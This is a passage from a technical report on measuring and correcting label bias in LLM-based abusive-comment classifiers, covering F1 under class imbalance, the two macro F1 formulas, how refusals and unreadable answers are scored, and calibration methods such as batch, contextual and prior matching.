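| Mistral, with a definition | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
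| Qwen, as an expert moderator | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Always "offensive" | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

LLaMA and Mistral caught most of the offensive comments in both test sets, but their precision was much lower on the imbalanced one. For Mistral, the change in class balance accounts for the whole drop. It flagged about 90% of the harmless comments in the balanced set. At that rate, its precision on the imbalanced set, where 13% of comments are offensive, should be 0.13, and it was 0.14.

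For LLaMA, the same calculation predicts a precision of 0.15. The actual precision was slightly lower, at 0.12, because LLaMA also flagged more of the harmless comments in the imbalanced set. LLaMA's figures are only rough, since the program that read the answers misread about 9% of the well-formed multiple-choice answers.

Qwen with the moderator prompt did poorly on the balanced set but had the highest F1 of the 44 model and prompt combinations on the imbalanced one. Its recall also rose from 0.31 to 0.56, so the class balance isn't the only reason for the improvement. Much of that rise in recall could be luck, because the balanced set had only about 42 offensive comments and each model answered once, with some randomness in the output.

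It would be easy to conclude from the falling scores that the models cope badly with imbalanced data. Compared with a constant classifier, however, they did better on it. On the balanced set, only 3 of the 44 combinations scored higher than always answering "offensive". On the imbalanced set, 28 did. (Some of the scores are too low in both cases, because the study counted unreadable answers as "not offensive".)

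This follows from the arithmetic of F1. A classifier has a higher positive-class F1 than the constant one only if

share of positives missed < (1 − p) × share of negatives left unflagged.

On a balanced test set, a model that leaves 60% of the harmless comments unflagged must miss fewer than 30% of the offensive ones to get a higher F1 on the offensive class than a model that flags everything. When only 13% of the comments are offensive, it can miss up to 52%. Balanced test sets therefore penalize cautious classifiers, and a model that flags nearly everything will get a higher F1 than most.

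Fine-tuning raised the best F1 to 0.84 on the balanced set and 0.62 on the imbalanced one, both from Gemma but with different prompts and training data. The effect of class balance on F1 can explain most of this 26% relative drop, though Adl Zarabi and colleagues conclude from it that class imbalance remains an open challenge. The model that scored 0.84 caught 86% of the offensive comments and flagged 19% of the others, and those same rates would give an F1 of only 0.55 if 13% of the comments were offensive. The best score on the imbalanced set was above 0.55, and it reached 0.70 when the researchers trained on balanced data.

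Re-weighting a model's error rates for a new class balance predicts its F1 only if the model itself stays the same. Gemma, fine-tuned on balanced data, had an F1 of 0.84 with a plain yes-or-no question. In a separate run, Adl Zarabi and colleagues again fine-tuned it on balanced data and asked the same question about the imbalanced test set. It still caught 86% of the offensive comments but flagged about two-thirds of the harmless ones, so its F1 was 0.28 instead of the 0.55 expected from the first run's error rates. The harmless comments in both test sets came from the same corpus, so the difference probably arose in training.

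Even a 13% positive class may be too large to represent many uses. Adl Zarabi and colleagues cite Tonneau and colleagues' finding that 2% to 3% of posts on a typical day of Twitter were hateful. DKHate has a larger positive class partly because its annotators counted all profanity as offensive and because its creators found some of the comments by searching for offensive words.

### The cut-off that maximises F1

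The best cut-off for F1 depends on prevalence. F1 is twice the number of correct positives, divided by the sum of predicted positives and actual positives. Labelling one more comment abusive adds 1 to the denominator and, if the comment has probability s of being abusive, adds 2s to the numerator on average. This raises F1 if 2s is larger than the current F1, so a comment is worth labelling abusive when s is more than half of F1, which varies with prevalence.

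Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when a classifier's probabilities match true frequencies, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is half of the highest F1 the classifier can achieve. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this cut-off is never above 0.5. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) proves a more general version, for F-scores that weight precision and recall unequally, and shows that no other kind of rule can do better than a cut-off.

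When abuse is rarer, the highest achievable F1 is usually lower, which lowers the probability cut-off. But each comment's probability of being abusive also falls, often faster than the cut-off does. The table shows the result for the 100 comments from the start of the report, whose log-odds fell into four bands. Compared with the original set, the 50% column has four times as many abusive comments in each band, and the 5% column has five times as many harmless ones.

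| Comments labelled abusive | F1, 50% abusive | F1, 20% abusive | F1, 5% abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds above 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Log-odds above 0 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Log-odds above −1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The best cut-off moves from −1 to 0 to 1, although the scores rank the comments equally well in all three columns. In the 20% column, the highest F1 is 0.56, so the rule is to label a comment abusive if its probability is above 0.28. A cut-off of 0 fits this rule, because a third of the comments with log-odds between 0 and 1 are abusive, but only 16% of those between −1 and 0 are.

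The cut-off with the highest F1 also labels too many comments abusive in every column. At 20%, for instance, it labels 30 comments abusive when only 20 are. Tuning a classifier for F1 can therefore give it a positive relative bias.

The effect can be extreme with a weak classifier. Gaim and colleagues didn't publish Gemma's label probabilities, but signal detection theory gives an estimate of its F1 at different cut-offs from its zero-shot discriminability of 0.63. On the balanced Tigrinya comments, its F1 would peak at about 0.68 if it labelled roughly 85% of them abusive. On ordinary comments, with 14.3% abusive, the peak would be about 0.32, with roughly 32% labelled abusive. A developer who applied the cut-off tuned on the balanced set to ordinary comments would flag about 80% of them and get an F1 of 0.28.

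A classifier whose scores contain no information gets its highest expected F1 by labelling everything positive. Lipton and colleagues saw this happen when they assigned subject terms from a vocabulary of 26,853 to biomedical articles, choosing a separate cut-off for each term to maximise macro F1. The system assigned "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles. The F1 for that term was below 0.001, but with thousands of terms in the average, nobody would have noticed it from the overall score.

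Choosing the cut-off from a small sample adds a further risk. Lipton and colleagues show that when the scores are uninformative and the sample has fewer than (1 − p)/p² items, where p is the prevalence, there is a fixed chance that labelling only the top-scoring item as positive will look best. That would put the cut-off at the wrong end of the scale. At a prevalence of 5%, this applies to samples of fewer than 380 items.

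### Two formulas for macro F1

The other metric called "macro F1", the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, penalizes label bias less. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that it is never lower than the average of the class F1 scores. The two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. For a class with at least one correct prediction, precision equals recall only when the predicted count equals the true count, so the two metrics differ whenever a classifier has label bias. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a classifier gives 10,100 of 10,200 items the same label, which is correct for only 100 of them. The average of its class F1 scores is 0.02, but the harmonic mean of its average precision and average recall is 0.50.

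This matters for Gemma at 14.3% abusive:

| Gemma's prompt | Average of the class F1 scores | Harmonic mean of average precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Four examples | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Which prompt scores higher depends on the formula. With four examples in the prompt, Gemma labels about the right number of comments abusive, so the formulas give it similar scores. Without examples, it labels nearly four times as many comments abusive as it should, and the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall hides much of that error. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the class F1 scores for this reason.

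Many papers don't specify which formula they used. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from recent shared tasks and found a formula for the evaluation metric in only 23.8% of them. One team reported developing its system without knowing that the organisers used the other macro F1 formula.

If a paper reports macro precision and macro recall, readers can often work out how it calculated macro F1. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a worked example with a macro precision of 80.1%, a macro recall of 74.4% and a macro F1 of 75.7%. The harmonic mean of the first two figures is 77.1%, so the macro F1 must be the average of the class F1 scores.

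Confusing macro F1 with positive-class F1 is an even easier mistake, and usually a larger one. The best system in *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection for Danish* (2019), the paper that introduced DKHate, had a macro F1 of 0.699. Adl Zarabi and colleagues point out that this is the average of 0.921 for harmless comments and 0.476 for offensive ones. Their best result on imbalanced data without extra balancing was an F1 of 0.62 for offensive comments, which is lower than 0.699 but better than the 0.476 it should be compared with. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test splits.

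### When F1 is a good choice

On imbalanced data, F1 is usually far more informative than accuracy. If 14.3% of comments are abusive, a classifier that never flags anything is 86% accurate. At that prevalence, Gemma would be 53% accurate without examples and 79% accurate with them. The classifier that flags nothing would therefore have the highest accuracy, but its positive-class F1 is 0. In the Danish study, after fine-tuning on imbalanced data, LLaMA missed every offensive comment in the imbalanced test set when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Its positive-class F1 of 0 made the failure obvious.

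Positive-class F1 also ignores harmless comments that the model labels correctly. Suppose someone adds 900 bland comments to the 100-comment example and the model labels all of them harmless. Accuracy rises from 78% to 98% and macro F1 from 0.71 to 0.77, but positive-class F1 stays at 0.56. An unchanged score is right for a moderation team, because the model has become no better at finding abuse. The team cares about how much of the abuse it catches (recall) and how much of its review queue is abuse (precision), and F1 is high only when both are high.

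Macro F1 is suitable when errors in either class matter and the test set has the same class balance as the texts the model will label. Opitz suggests that macro F1 may be popular because it is sensitive to label counts, so a high score requires good results in each class and a sensible overall distribution. That sensitivity is a drawback when the class balance in use is unknown or likely to change.

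Positive-class F1 is therefore a sensible choice when the positive class is what matters, the test set has a realistic prevalence, and a miss is about as bad as a false alarm. The last condition is needed because F1 treats the two errors as equally bad. A platform that hides flagged comments automatically may consider false alarms much worse than misses, while one that sends them to human reviewers may consider misses worse. The cut-off with the highest F1 is probably wrong for both platforms.

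When the test set is balanced but real comments are not, researchers can still estimate F1 at a realistic prevalence from the true-positive and false-positive rates, as in the Gemma example. Opitz recommends publishing recall for each class partly for this reason, because precision from a balanced test set can't be applied to real comments in the same way. He also warns that such an estimate assumes the test set and the texts in use differ only in class balance. Adl Zarabi and colleagues recommend always testing at the natural class balance too, which avoids that assumption but needs many more labelled comments. At 2% prevalence, a test set with 450 abusive comments, the number in the Tigrinya test set, would need about 22,500 comments in total.

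## How should refusals and unreadable answers be counted?

A model that writes its answers may refuse, hedge, repeat the comment or name both labels instead of choosing one. Whoever scores the outputs needs a rule for these cases, and that rule can make the model look biased toward a label when it isn't, or hide a bias it has.

The kinds of invalid answers vary a lot between models. In tests by Dönmez and colleagues, the Dolly models often answered both "yes" and "no", while Llama 2-Chat 13B mostly refused or objected that the post was hypothetical. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) separates indeterminate answers, such as "Ambiguous", from refusals and answers that ran past the length limit.

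### Three rules for the same answers

Researchers mostly use one of three rules:

- Drop the item. Zhang and colleagues did this, and so did *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), where at most 2.7% of the outputs were unreadable.
- Count the item as an error. *TIPS* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions, does this and reports the share of valid answers separately.
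- Assign the item to the negative class, as Adl Zarabi and colleagues did with Danish comments.

A scorer can count a refusal or unreadable answer as an error in two ways. It can assign the opposite of the true label, which adds a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the other, or it can treat "no answer" as a separate label, which adds only the false negative.

Suppose a model must label 100 comments, 20 of which are abusive. It calls 9 of the abusive comments abusive and 3 harmless, and gives no readable answer for 8. Of the 80 harmless comments, it calls 9 abusive and 59 harmless, and gives no readable answer for 12.

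| Treatment of the 20 unreadable answers | Labelled abusive | Predicted-positive rate | Relative bias | Positive-class F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 18 of 80 | 22.5% | +50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Error, scored as the opposite label | 30 of 100 | 30% | +50% | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Error, scored as a separate label | 18 of 100 | 18% | −10% | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Scored as "harmless" | 18 of 100 | 18% | −10% | 0.47 | 0.68 |

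When it answers, the model over-labels abuse, giving 18 "abusive" labels to a group of comments that includes only 12 abusive ones. Scoring the unreadable answers as "harmless" hides this and makes the model appear to under-label abuse slightly. Scoring them as the opposite label adds 12 "abusive" labels that the model never gave.

A separate label can also artificially lower macro F1, because software that averages F1 over every label it finds will include "no answer", whose F1 is zero. In the example, macro F1 would fall from 0.65 to 0.43. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which tested LLMs on German survey responses, avoided this by keeping failed outputs in the data but leaving their category out of the average.

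Label bias is best measured by counting only the readable answers and comparing them with the true labels of the same items. A measure of a system's usefulness should treat an unreadable answer as the system would. If a platform publishes any comment that its model fails to label, an unreadable answer should count as "harmless". The triage study simulated a workflow that sent such cases to a person, so unreadable answers would add to the workload.

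The counting rule matters little when almost every answer is readable. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), only 1.51% of the outputs were invalid. But even that rate could matter if the positive class were very rare. If 20 of 1,000 comments were abusive, 15 unreadable answers could affect most of the abusive ones.

### A failure to answer in Tigrinya

Llama-3.2 3B stopped calling every Tigrinya comment abusive once it had examples, mostly because many of its answers were invalid. Gaim and colleagues found that over 61% were invalid, which lowered its accuracy from 51% to 19%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

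About 350 of the 900 answers were valid, and about 173 of those were correct. The published F1 scores fit a confusion matrix that counts every invalid answer as the opposite of the true label, with about 119 abusive and 54 harmless comments labelled correctly. In that matrix, the model appears to label 57% of the comments abusive, but many of those labels are actually invalid answers to harmless comments.

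The true share of all comments that the model labelled "abusive" is between 13% and 33%, depending on how its wrong answers were divided between the classes. As a share of valid answers alone, it is between 34% and 85%, so we can't tell from the scores whether the bias reversed. The valid answers were right only about half the time. If the model was purely guessing, and gave valid answers equally often for both classes, about 69% of those answers were "abusive" and it still over-labelled abuse. Under the same assumptions, the share is about 34% when the prompt also included video context, which would be a reversal.

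### Unreadable answers in Danish

Adl Zarabi and colleagues later reread their saved zero-shot outputs and found that 21.5% of those scored "not offensive" were unreadable. The rate ranged from 1% to 98%, depending on the model and prompt. For a prompt that asked for a missing word, it was 86% to 98% across all four models.

Gemma's answers were unreadable 96% of the time when the prompt asked what kind of speech act the comment performed, 41% with a plain yes-or-no question, and 3% when the prompt asked whether the comment excluded others or asserted dominance. Its recall on the balanced test set was 0.14, 0.40 and 0.64 respectively. Much of this difference in recall may come from the format of Gemma's answers, so the lower recall with the first two questions doesn't necessarily mean that they made Gemma more tolerant of offensive language.

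The rates of readable answers are hard to reconcile with some of the scores. LLaMA's precision and recall on the missing-word prompt imply that about a quarter of the comments were scored "offensive", but only 14% of its answers were counted as readable. The re-reading may have used stricter rules than the original program or covered more runs.

Adl Zarabi and colleagues also recalculated macro F1 using only the readable outputs, averaged over the eleven prompts. Each cell gives the original score, then the corrected one.

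| Model | Balanced, before fine-tuning | Balanced, fine-tuned | 13% offensive, before fine-tuning | 13% offensive, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.47 → 0.46 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| Gemma | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Qwen | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.47 |

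Most of the corrections are small, but fine-tuned Qwen overtakes Gemma on the balanced set. On the imbalanced set, the correction slightly lowers the scores of all four models before fine-tuning, probably because 87% of the comments in that set are harmless, so an unreadable answer scored as "not offensive" usually counts as correct.

The corrected scores exclude unreadable answers. On the balanced set, only 49% of fine-tuned Qwen's outputs and 26% of fine-tuned LLaMA's were readable. If the models gave readable answers mainly to easy comments, the corrected scores overstate their performance.

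### When the parser is at fault

Sometimes the model gives a valid answer, but the parser, the program that extracts the label, fails to recognize it. Guo and Yuan found that some models write "toxic" as two tokens, "to" and "xic". A parser that checks only the first token would reject every "toxic" answer. If "clean" is a single token, the parser would still accept every "clean" answer, so the model would appear never to call anything toxic. Guo and Yuan avoided this by matching the full text of the answer.

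Parsing errors can also depend on the number of examples in the prompt, so they are a particular risk when comparing zero-shot and few-shot prompts. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B sort 200 news articles into four topics, then ran two parsers on the same outputs.

| Examples in the prompt | Unreadable, original parser | Unreadable, corrected parser | Macro F1, original parser | Macro F1, corrected parser |
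|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 62% | 0% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 76% | 2% | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 2% | 0.51 | 0.78 |

Five examples appeared to cut F1 by 0.54 with the original parser, but by 0.12 with the corrected one. Dwivedi and Soni blame wordy answers in which the label came at the end of a sentence, but the original parser as printed searches the whole answer for the label and should have found it. It is therefore unclear what caused the failures and how often other studies would have the same problem.

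Adding examples to the prompt can also reduce invalid answers. When Guo and Yuan used "right" and "left" as the labels, Qwen3.5 gave some other answer 45% to 74% of the time with few examples, but mostly kept to the two labels with many. When it did use the labels, it chose between them fairly evenly. Counting all the other answers as "left" would have made the model appear strongly biased towards "left" with few examples and less so with many.

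One safeguard is to compare prompts only on items where every prompt produced a readable answer. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, did this with three prompts. Mistral 7B gave unreadable answers for 2,771 of 38,377 documents. Removing those documents raised its accuracy by about three points on every prompt and widened the gap between two of the prompts from 2.4 to 2.9 points, without changing their order. The comparison is fairer, but it doesn't measure performance on the excluded items.

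### Refusals

Refusals need separate treatment because they may be more common for one class. If a model refuses a share r₁ of the abusive comments and r₀ of the harmless ones, dropping the refusals changes the prevalence from p to

p′ = p(1 − r₁) / [p(1 − r₁) + (1 − p)(1 − r₀)].

In the 100-comment example, the model failed to answer for 40% of the abusive comments and 15% of the harmless ones. If those were all refusals, dropping them would lower the prevalence of abusive comments from 20% to 15%. F1 depends on prevalence, so scoring two models this way on the same dataset effectively evaluates them on different test sets.

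Older models sometimes refused a large share of inputs. In the study by Dönmez and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat 13B refused about 48% of the posts, with the rate ranging from 34% to 63% depending on the prompt. It gave more invalid answers to posts with profanity, which human annotators also labelled offensive more often. Dropping its invalid answers would therefore probably have removed more offensive posts than harmless ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave one invalid answer each.

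More recent measurements are mixed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, invalid answers of all kinds made up 15.3% of Gemma 12B's answers, 5% of QwQ 32B's, 3.9% of Llama 8B's and 3.6% of Gemma 27B's. A prompt that guided the model through its reasoning cut Llama's refusals to 0.07%, so the refusal rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) covers hate speech in posts with images and text. GPT-5 refused 261 of the posts, or 22%. At least 90 of those contained hateful elements but were not hateful overall, because they were satire or condemned hate, for example. These are the harmless posts that a model is most likely to flag by mistake, so dropping them could make its false-positive rate look too low.

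The same result undermines a fourth rule, counting refusals as positive labels. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) did this with 144 refused memes, assuming that the model's safety filter reacts to hateful content. In the 100-comment example, this would raise the predicted-positive rate to 38%. The rule may suit a platform that hides whatever its model refuses to process, but it treats the safety filter as part of the classifier.

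Refusal rates from other tasks are poor estimates of how often models refuse to label text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting hateful text politely and found refusal rates from 2.7% to 32.5%. Rewriting requires a model to produce new text based on the abuse, and models may refuse to do that more often than they refuse to give a one-word label.

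Refusals are also hard to count. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, detected them with a list of common phrases and a small judge model. People checked 500 of the supposed refusals and found a real answer in 27%.

### Forcing a valid answer

Constrained decoding prevents most unreadable answers by restricting the model to permitted tokens at each step. Structured output, a related feature of many commercial services, makes the answer fit a set format, such as a field that accepts only "abusive" or "harmless". Either method keeps answers within the label set and removes most of the need for a parser.

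Neither method corrects label bias. A model biased toward "unsafe" regardless of the text will still output it when "safe" is the only alternative. Guo and Yuan's comparison of label probabilities also forces a choice between two words, and it usually produced nearly the same share of positive labels as letting the model write its answer freely.

A forced choice can also hide a refusal. Suppose a model gives 99% of its probability to the start of a refusal, 0.6% to "abusive" and 0.4% to "harmless". If it is restricted to the two labels, it answers "abusive", and the result looks like any other label. The label log-odds are only 0.41, so a small offset towards "harmless" would have reversed the answer. Recording the total probability of the permitted labels would reveal such cases in an open model. With a closed model, a researcher can add "cannot answer" as a third permitted label, although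 its wording and position may affect how often the model uses it.

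## Can the bias be corrected?

Most corrections for label bias shift every score by the same amount, so they can help only if the scores already separate the classes. The right shift is hard to find. Several methods estimate it without labelled texts, and some work well on balanced test sets. Where abuse is rare, however, these methods can make an unbiased classifier worse, so it is safer to estimate the shift from a small labelled sample.

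### Four methods that need no labels

All four methods subtract a reference value r from the label log-odds:

corrected log-odds = ℓ(x) − r

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, estimates r from inputs with no content. The user keeps the prompt and its examples but puts "N/A" where the text would go, and reads the label probabilities. The user then does the same with an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word, averages the three results, and sets r to the log-odds of the averaged probabilities. In one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, so that input alone would give r = log(0.618/0.382) = 0.48. The method assumes that an unbiased model would score every label equally on an input with no content.

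Domain-context calibration, from Fei and colleagues, uses the strings of random words described earlier. In the version that Reif and Schwartz tested, the user makes 20 strings, each as long as an average text, from words randomly drawn from the test texts, and averages the model's label probabilities over them. The method relies on such strings favouring neither label, which is doubtful in abuse detection because one slur can be strong evidence of abuse.

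Batch calibration uses the texts themselves and needs no extra calls to the model. For N texts,

r = [ℓ(x₁) + … + ℓ(x_N)] / N

Some versions average the probabilities instead of the log-odds. Either way, the method assumes that the average text lies on the boundary between the classes, which is reasonable only if the classes are about equally common.

Prior matching replaces that assumption with an explicit target. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, choose the shift that makes the model's average probability for each class equal a target share. With two classes and a target share π for "abusive", r is the value for which

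[σ(ℓ(x₁) − r) + … + σ(ℓ(x_N) − r)] / N = π

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. A simple search finds r. Liusie and colleagues set equal targets in their experiments, but the formula works with any target.

### Gains, and a failure on hate speech

In the original tests, contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0% with eight examples in the prompt. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy on news topics without examples rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. Calibration had little room to help where the model already did well, and the largest GPT-3 went from 95.6% to 95.3% on film reviews with eight examples. The gain also depended on the choice of empty input. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the input and 79.4% with "the man."

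Liusie and colleagues tested prior matching on Flan-T5 Large with six prompts and many sets of label words. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, average accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.9%, and the standard deviation across prompts and label words fell from 14.0 points to 1.6. The best possible cut-off, which they found using the test labels, gave 91.2%. On a paraphrase task, average accuracy rose from 65.4% to 79.1%, and the best possible cut-off gave 82.3%. Flan-T5's training had included similar tasks, so its scores may have separated the classes unusually well.

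Contextual calibration did less well in later tests. On Reif and Schwartz's 279 tasks, it improved Llama-2 models little or not at all, and it made label bias worse in the instruction-tuned ones. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed to improve instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suggest that instruction-tuned models rarely see placeholders or strings of random words in training, so their scores on these inputs may be a poor guide to their scores on real texts.

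Gundem and colleagues compared several corrections on nine datasets, including one of hateful and non-hateful tweets from HatEval. The table gives macro F1 on 256 tweets, with eight examples in the prompt, averaged over five random seeds. The last column shows their own method, supervised calibration, which uses the examples' labels.

| Model | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch | Supervised |
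|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The repeated 0.28 is the macro F1 of a classifier that gives every tweet the same label. Contextual and domain-context calibration gave all three models an accuracy of 38.67% with every seed, and a classifier that always chose a class making up 38.67% of the tweets would have a macro F1 of 0.279. That class is almost certainly "hate", the less common label in HatEval, so both methods made all three models label every tweet hateful. Qwen's uncorrected scores match those of a classifier that labels every tweet non-hateful, so contextual calibration switched its label for every tweet from non-hateful to hateful.

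A likely reason is that an empty input isn't neutral in this task. An empty tweet contains no hate, so an accurate model should label it "non-hate". If the model gives it log-odds of −4 for "hate", subtracting them adds 4 to the score of every real tweet and pushes most of them over the cut-off. An empty film review is closer to neutral. Anyone using contextual calibration for abuse detection can check for this problem by looking at the empty input's score before subtracting it.

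Batch calibration left Qwen's constant answer on the hate speech data unchanged, probably because the recorded probabilities were identical for every tweet, perhaps due to rounding. If the scores in a batch had differed, at least one would have been above the average and one below it, so the calibrated answers would have differed too. For the other two models, batch calibration raised macro F1 on this data. Averaged over all nine datasets with eight examples, it raised only Qwen's score, from 0.47 to 0.61, and slightly lowered Llama's and Mistral's.

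### Two tests that disagree

Two studies applied these corrections to balanced data and got very different results for batch calibration. In Guo and Yuan's 45 collapsed conditions, batch calibration restored balance in all of them and accuracy in 36, while contextual calibration repaired only 16.

Patel and colleagues applied both methods to their log-fault benchmark, using the probability the model gave to "anomaly". The table shows how many combinations of model and dataset were degenerate, meaning that the predicted-positive rate was below 15% or above 85%.

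| Prompt | No correction | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Retrieved examples | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

If we leave out the prompts with retrieved examples, the two studies' results for contextual calibration are fairly close. It reduced the number of degenerate cases in the log benchmark from 11 to 8, or by 27%, while Guo and Yuan's repair rate was 36%. Guo and Yuan counted only conditions that had already collapsed, so their rate can't show whether the method harmed any others. In the log benchmark it did, as two combinations became degenerate only after the correction.

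The researchers do disagree about batch calibration, perhaps because they averaged different quantities. Guo and Yuan subtracted the average log-odds. Patel and colleagues describe the method as using the average prediction, which suggests they averaged probabilities. With two labels, dividing each label's probability by its average is the same as setting the cut-off at the average probability.

Suppose a model gives 50 incidents a probability of 0.999 of being anomalous, another 40 a probability of 0.99, and the last 10 a probability of 0.1. The average probability is 0.91, and 90 of the 100 incidents are above it, so the correction changes nothing. The average log-odds are 5.07. The first 50 incidents have log-odds of 6.91 and the next 40 have 4.60, so averaging the log-odds instead labels half of the 100 incidents anomalous.

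The data may also matter. Computer logs are more repetitive than film reviews, and a model may give many five-line windows almost the same score. If 90% of the scores are identical, no cut-off can divide that group. A histogram of the scores in the log benchmark would show which explanation is right.

Neither test included a realistic class imbalance, and balanced data is the most favourable case for batch calibration.

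### When abuse is rare

Suppose 13% of comments are abusive, as in the Danish corpus. The log-odds of abusive comments have a mean of +1, those of harmless comments have a mean of −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The usual cut-off of 0 is halfway between the classes, so the model's scores don't favour either label. The average score is nevertheless

0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × (−1) = −0.74

because most comments are harmless. Batch calibration treats this as bias and subtracts it, which is the same as moving the cut-off from 0 to −0.74. The table compares this with other rules, assuming that the scores follow normal curves.

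| Rule | Cut-off | Labelled abusive | Precision | Recall | Positive-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Batch calibration | −0.74 | 47% | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Prior matching, target 50% | −0.77 | 48% | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Prior matching, target 13% | 1.64 | 4% | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Label the top-scoring 13% | 0.62 | 13% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

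Batch calibration makes the model label nearly half of the comments abusive and lowers F1 from 0.58 to 0.42. Prior matching with equal targets has about the same effect.

Giving prior matching the correct target of 13% causes the opposite error, because the method matches the average probability, not the share of comments labeled abusive. Many harmless comments here have a probability of 0.2 or 0.3. To bring the average down to 13%, the method has to lower every score so much that few comments remain above 0.5. A better rule is to rank the comments by probability and label the top 13% abusive, but this requires knowing the true share, which is often what researchers are trying to find out.

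Batch calibration can still be better than leaving a large bias uncorrected. If the model's scores were all 1 point higher, F1 without correction would be 0.37. Batch calibration subtracts the average score, which would also be 1 point higher, so its F1 would stay at 0.42.

### Methods that use labelled examples

Labeled examples make it possible to separate a model's bias from the class balance of the data. Reif and Schwartz do this with the examples already in the prompt, using a method they call leave-one-out calibration. They remove one example, have the model classify that example's text using the others, and record the label probabilities. After repeating this for each example, they average the probabilities within each true class and then across the classes. The log-odds of that average give r.

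Removing the example stops the model from copying its label, and averaging by class stops the more common class from dominating. With eight or sixteen examples, the method beat contextual and domain-context calibration by a wide margin on Llama-2 models, but with four it often only matched the better of the two.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, use a separate set of 100 labelled items with equal numbers from each class. They average the log-probability of each label over the set and subtract these averages from the scores of new items. With two classes, whose average log-odds are m₁ and m₀, this means

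r = (m₁ + m₀) / 2

This midpoint doesn't depend on how common each class is. In the example above, it is 0, so the method would correctly leave the cut-off where it was.

Bhatt and Ivanova tested twelve models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The largest gain in their detailed comparison was on yes-or-no reading questions, where the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.0% to 87.9% with RBCorr, 85.5% with batch calibration and 70.8% with contextual calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, RBCorr and batch calibration changed the same model's accuracy by less than a point, while contextual calibration lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points. All the test sets had balanced classes, so the comparison does not measure how well RBCorr handles skewed data.

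The corrections rarely carried over to a different prompt. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied the shift from one prompt format to another, with the same model and data, it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy in only 10.4% of cases. The success rate was also 10.4% between models and 21.9% between datasets. A study that compares zero-shot and few-shot prompts should therefore estimate a separate correction for each.

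Supervised calibration, by Gundem and colleagues, can also stretch or reverse the scores. With two classes, the formula is

corrected log-odds = w × ℓ(x) + b

A shift alone corresponds to w = 1, and a negative w reverses the ranking. The method puts some of the examples in a shorter prompt, has the model classify the rest, and repeats this with other selections and orders. It then fits w and b by logistic regression. One safeguard penalises values of w and b that give the same text different predictions with different sets of examples. Another limits how far the corrected scores can move from the original ones, and is stricter when the model is already accurate.

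The clearest evidence for reversing scores comes from a dataset of film reviews graded on a five-point scale. With eight examples, Qwen2-7B was 24% accurate without correction, 44% with supervised calibration, and 22% with a version of it that could only shift the scores. Across all the models and numbers of examples, macro F1 averaged 11.1 points higher with supervised calibration than with no correction, and 7.1 points higher than with batch calibration.

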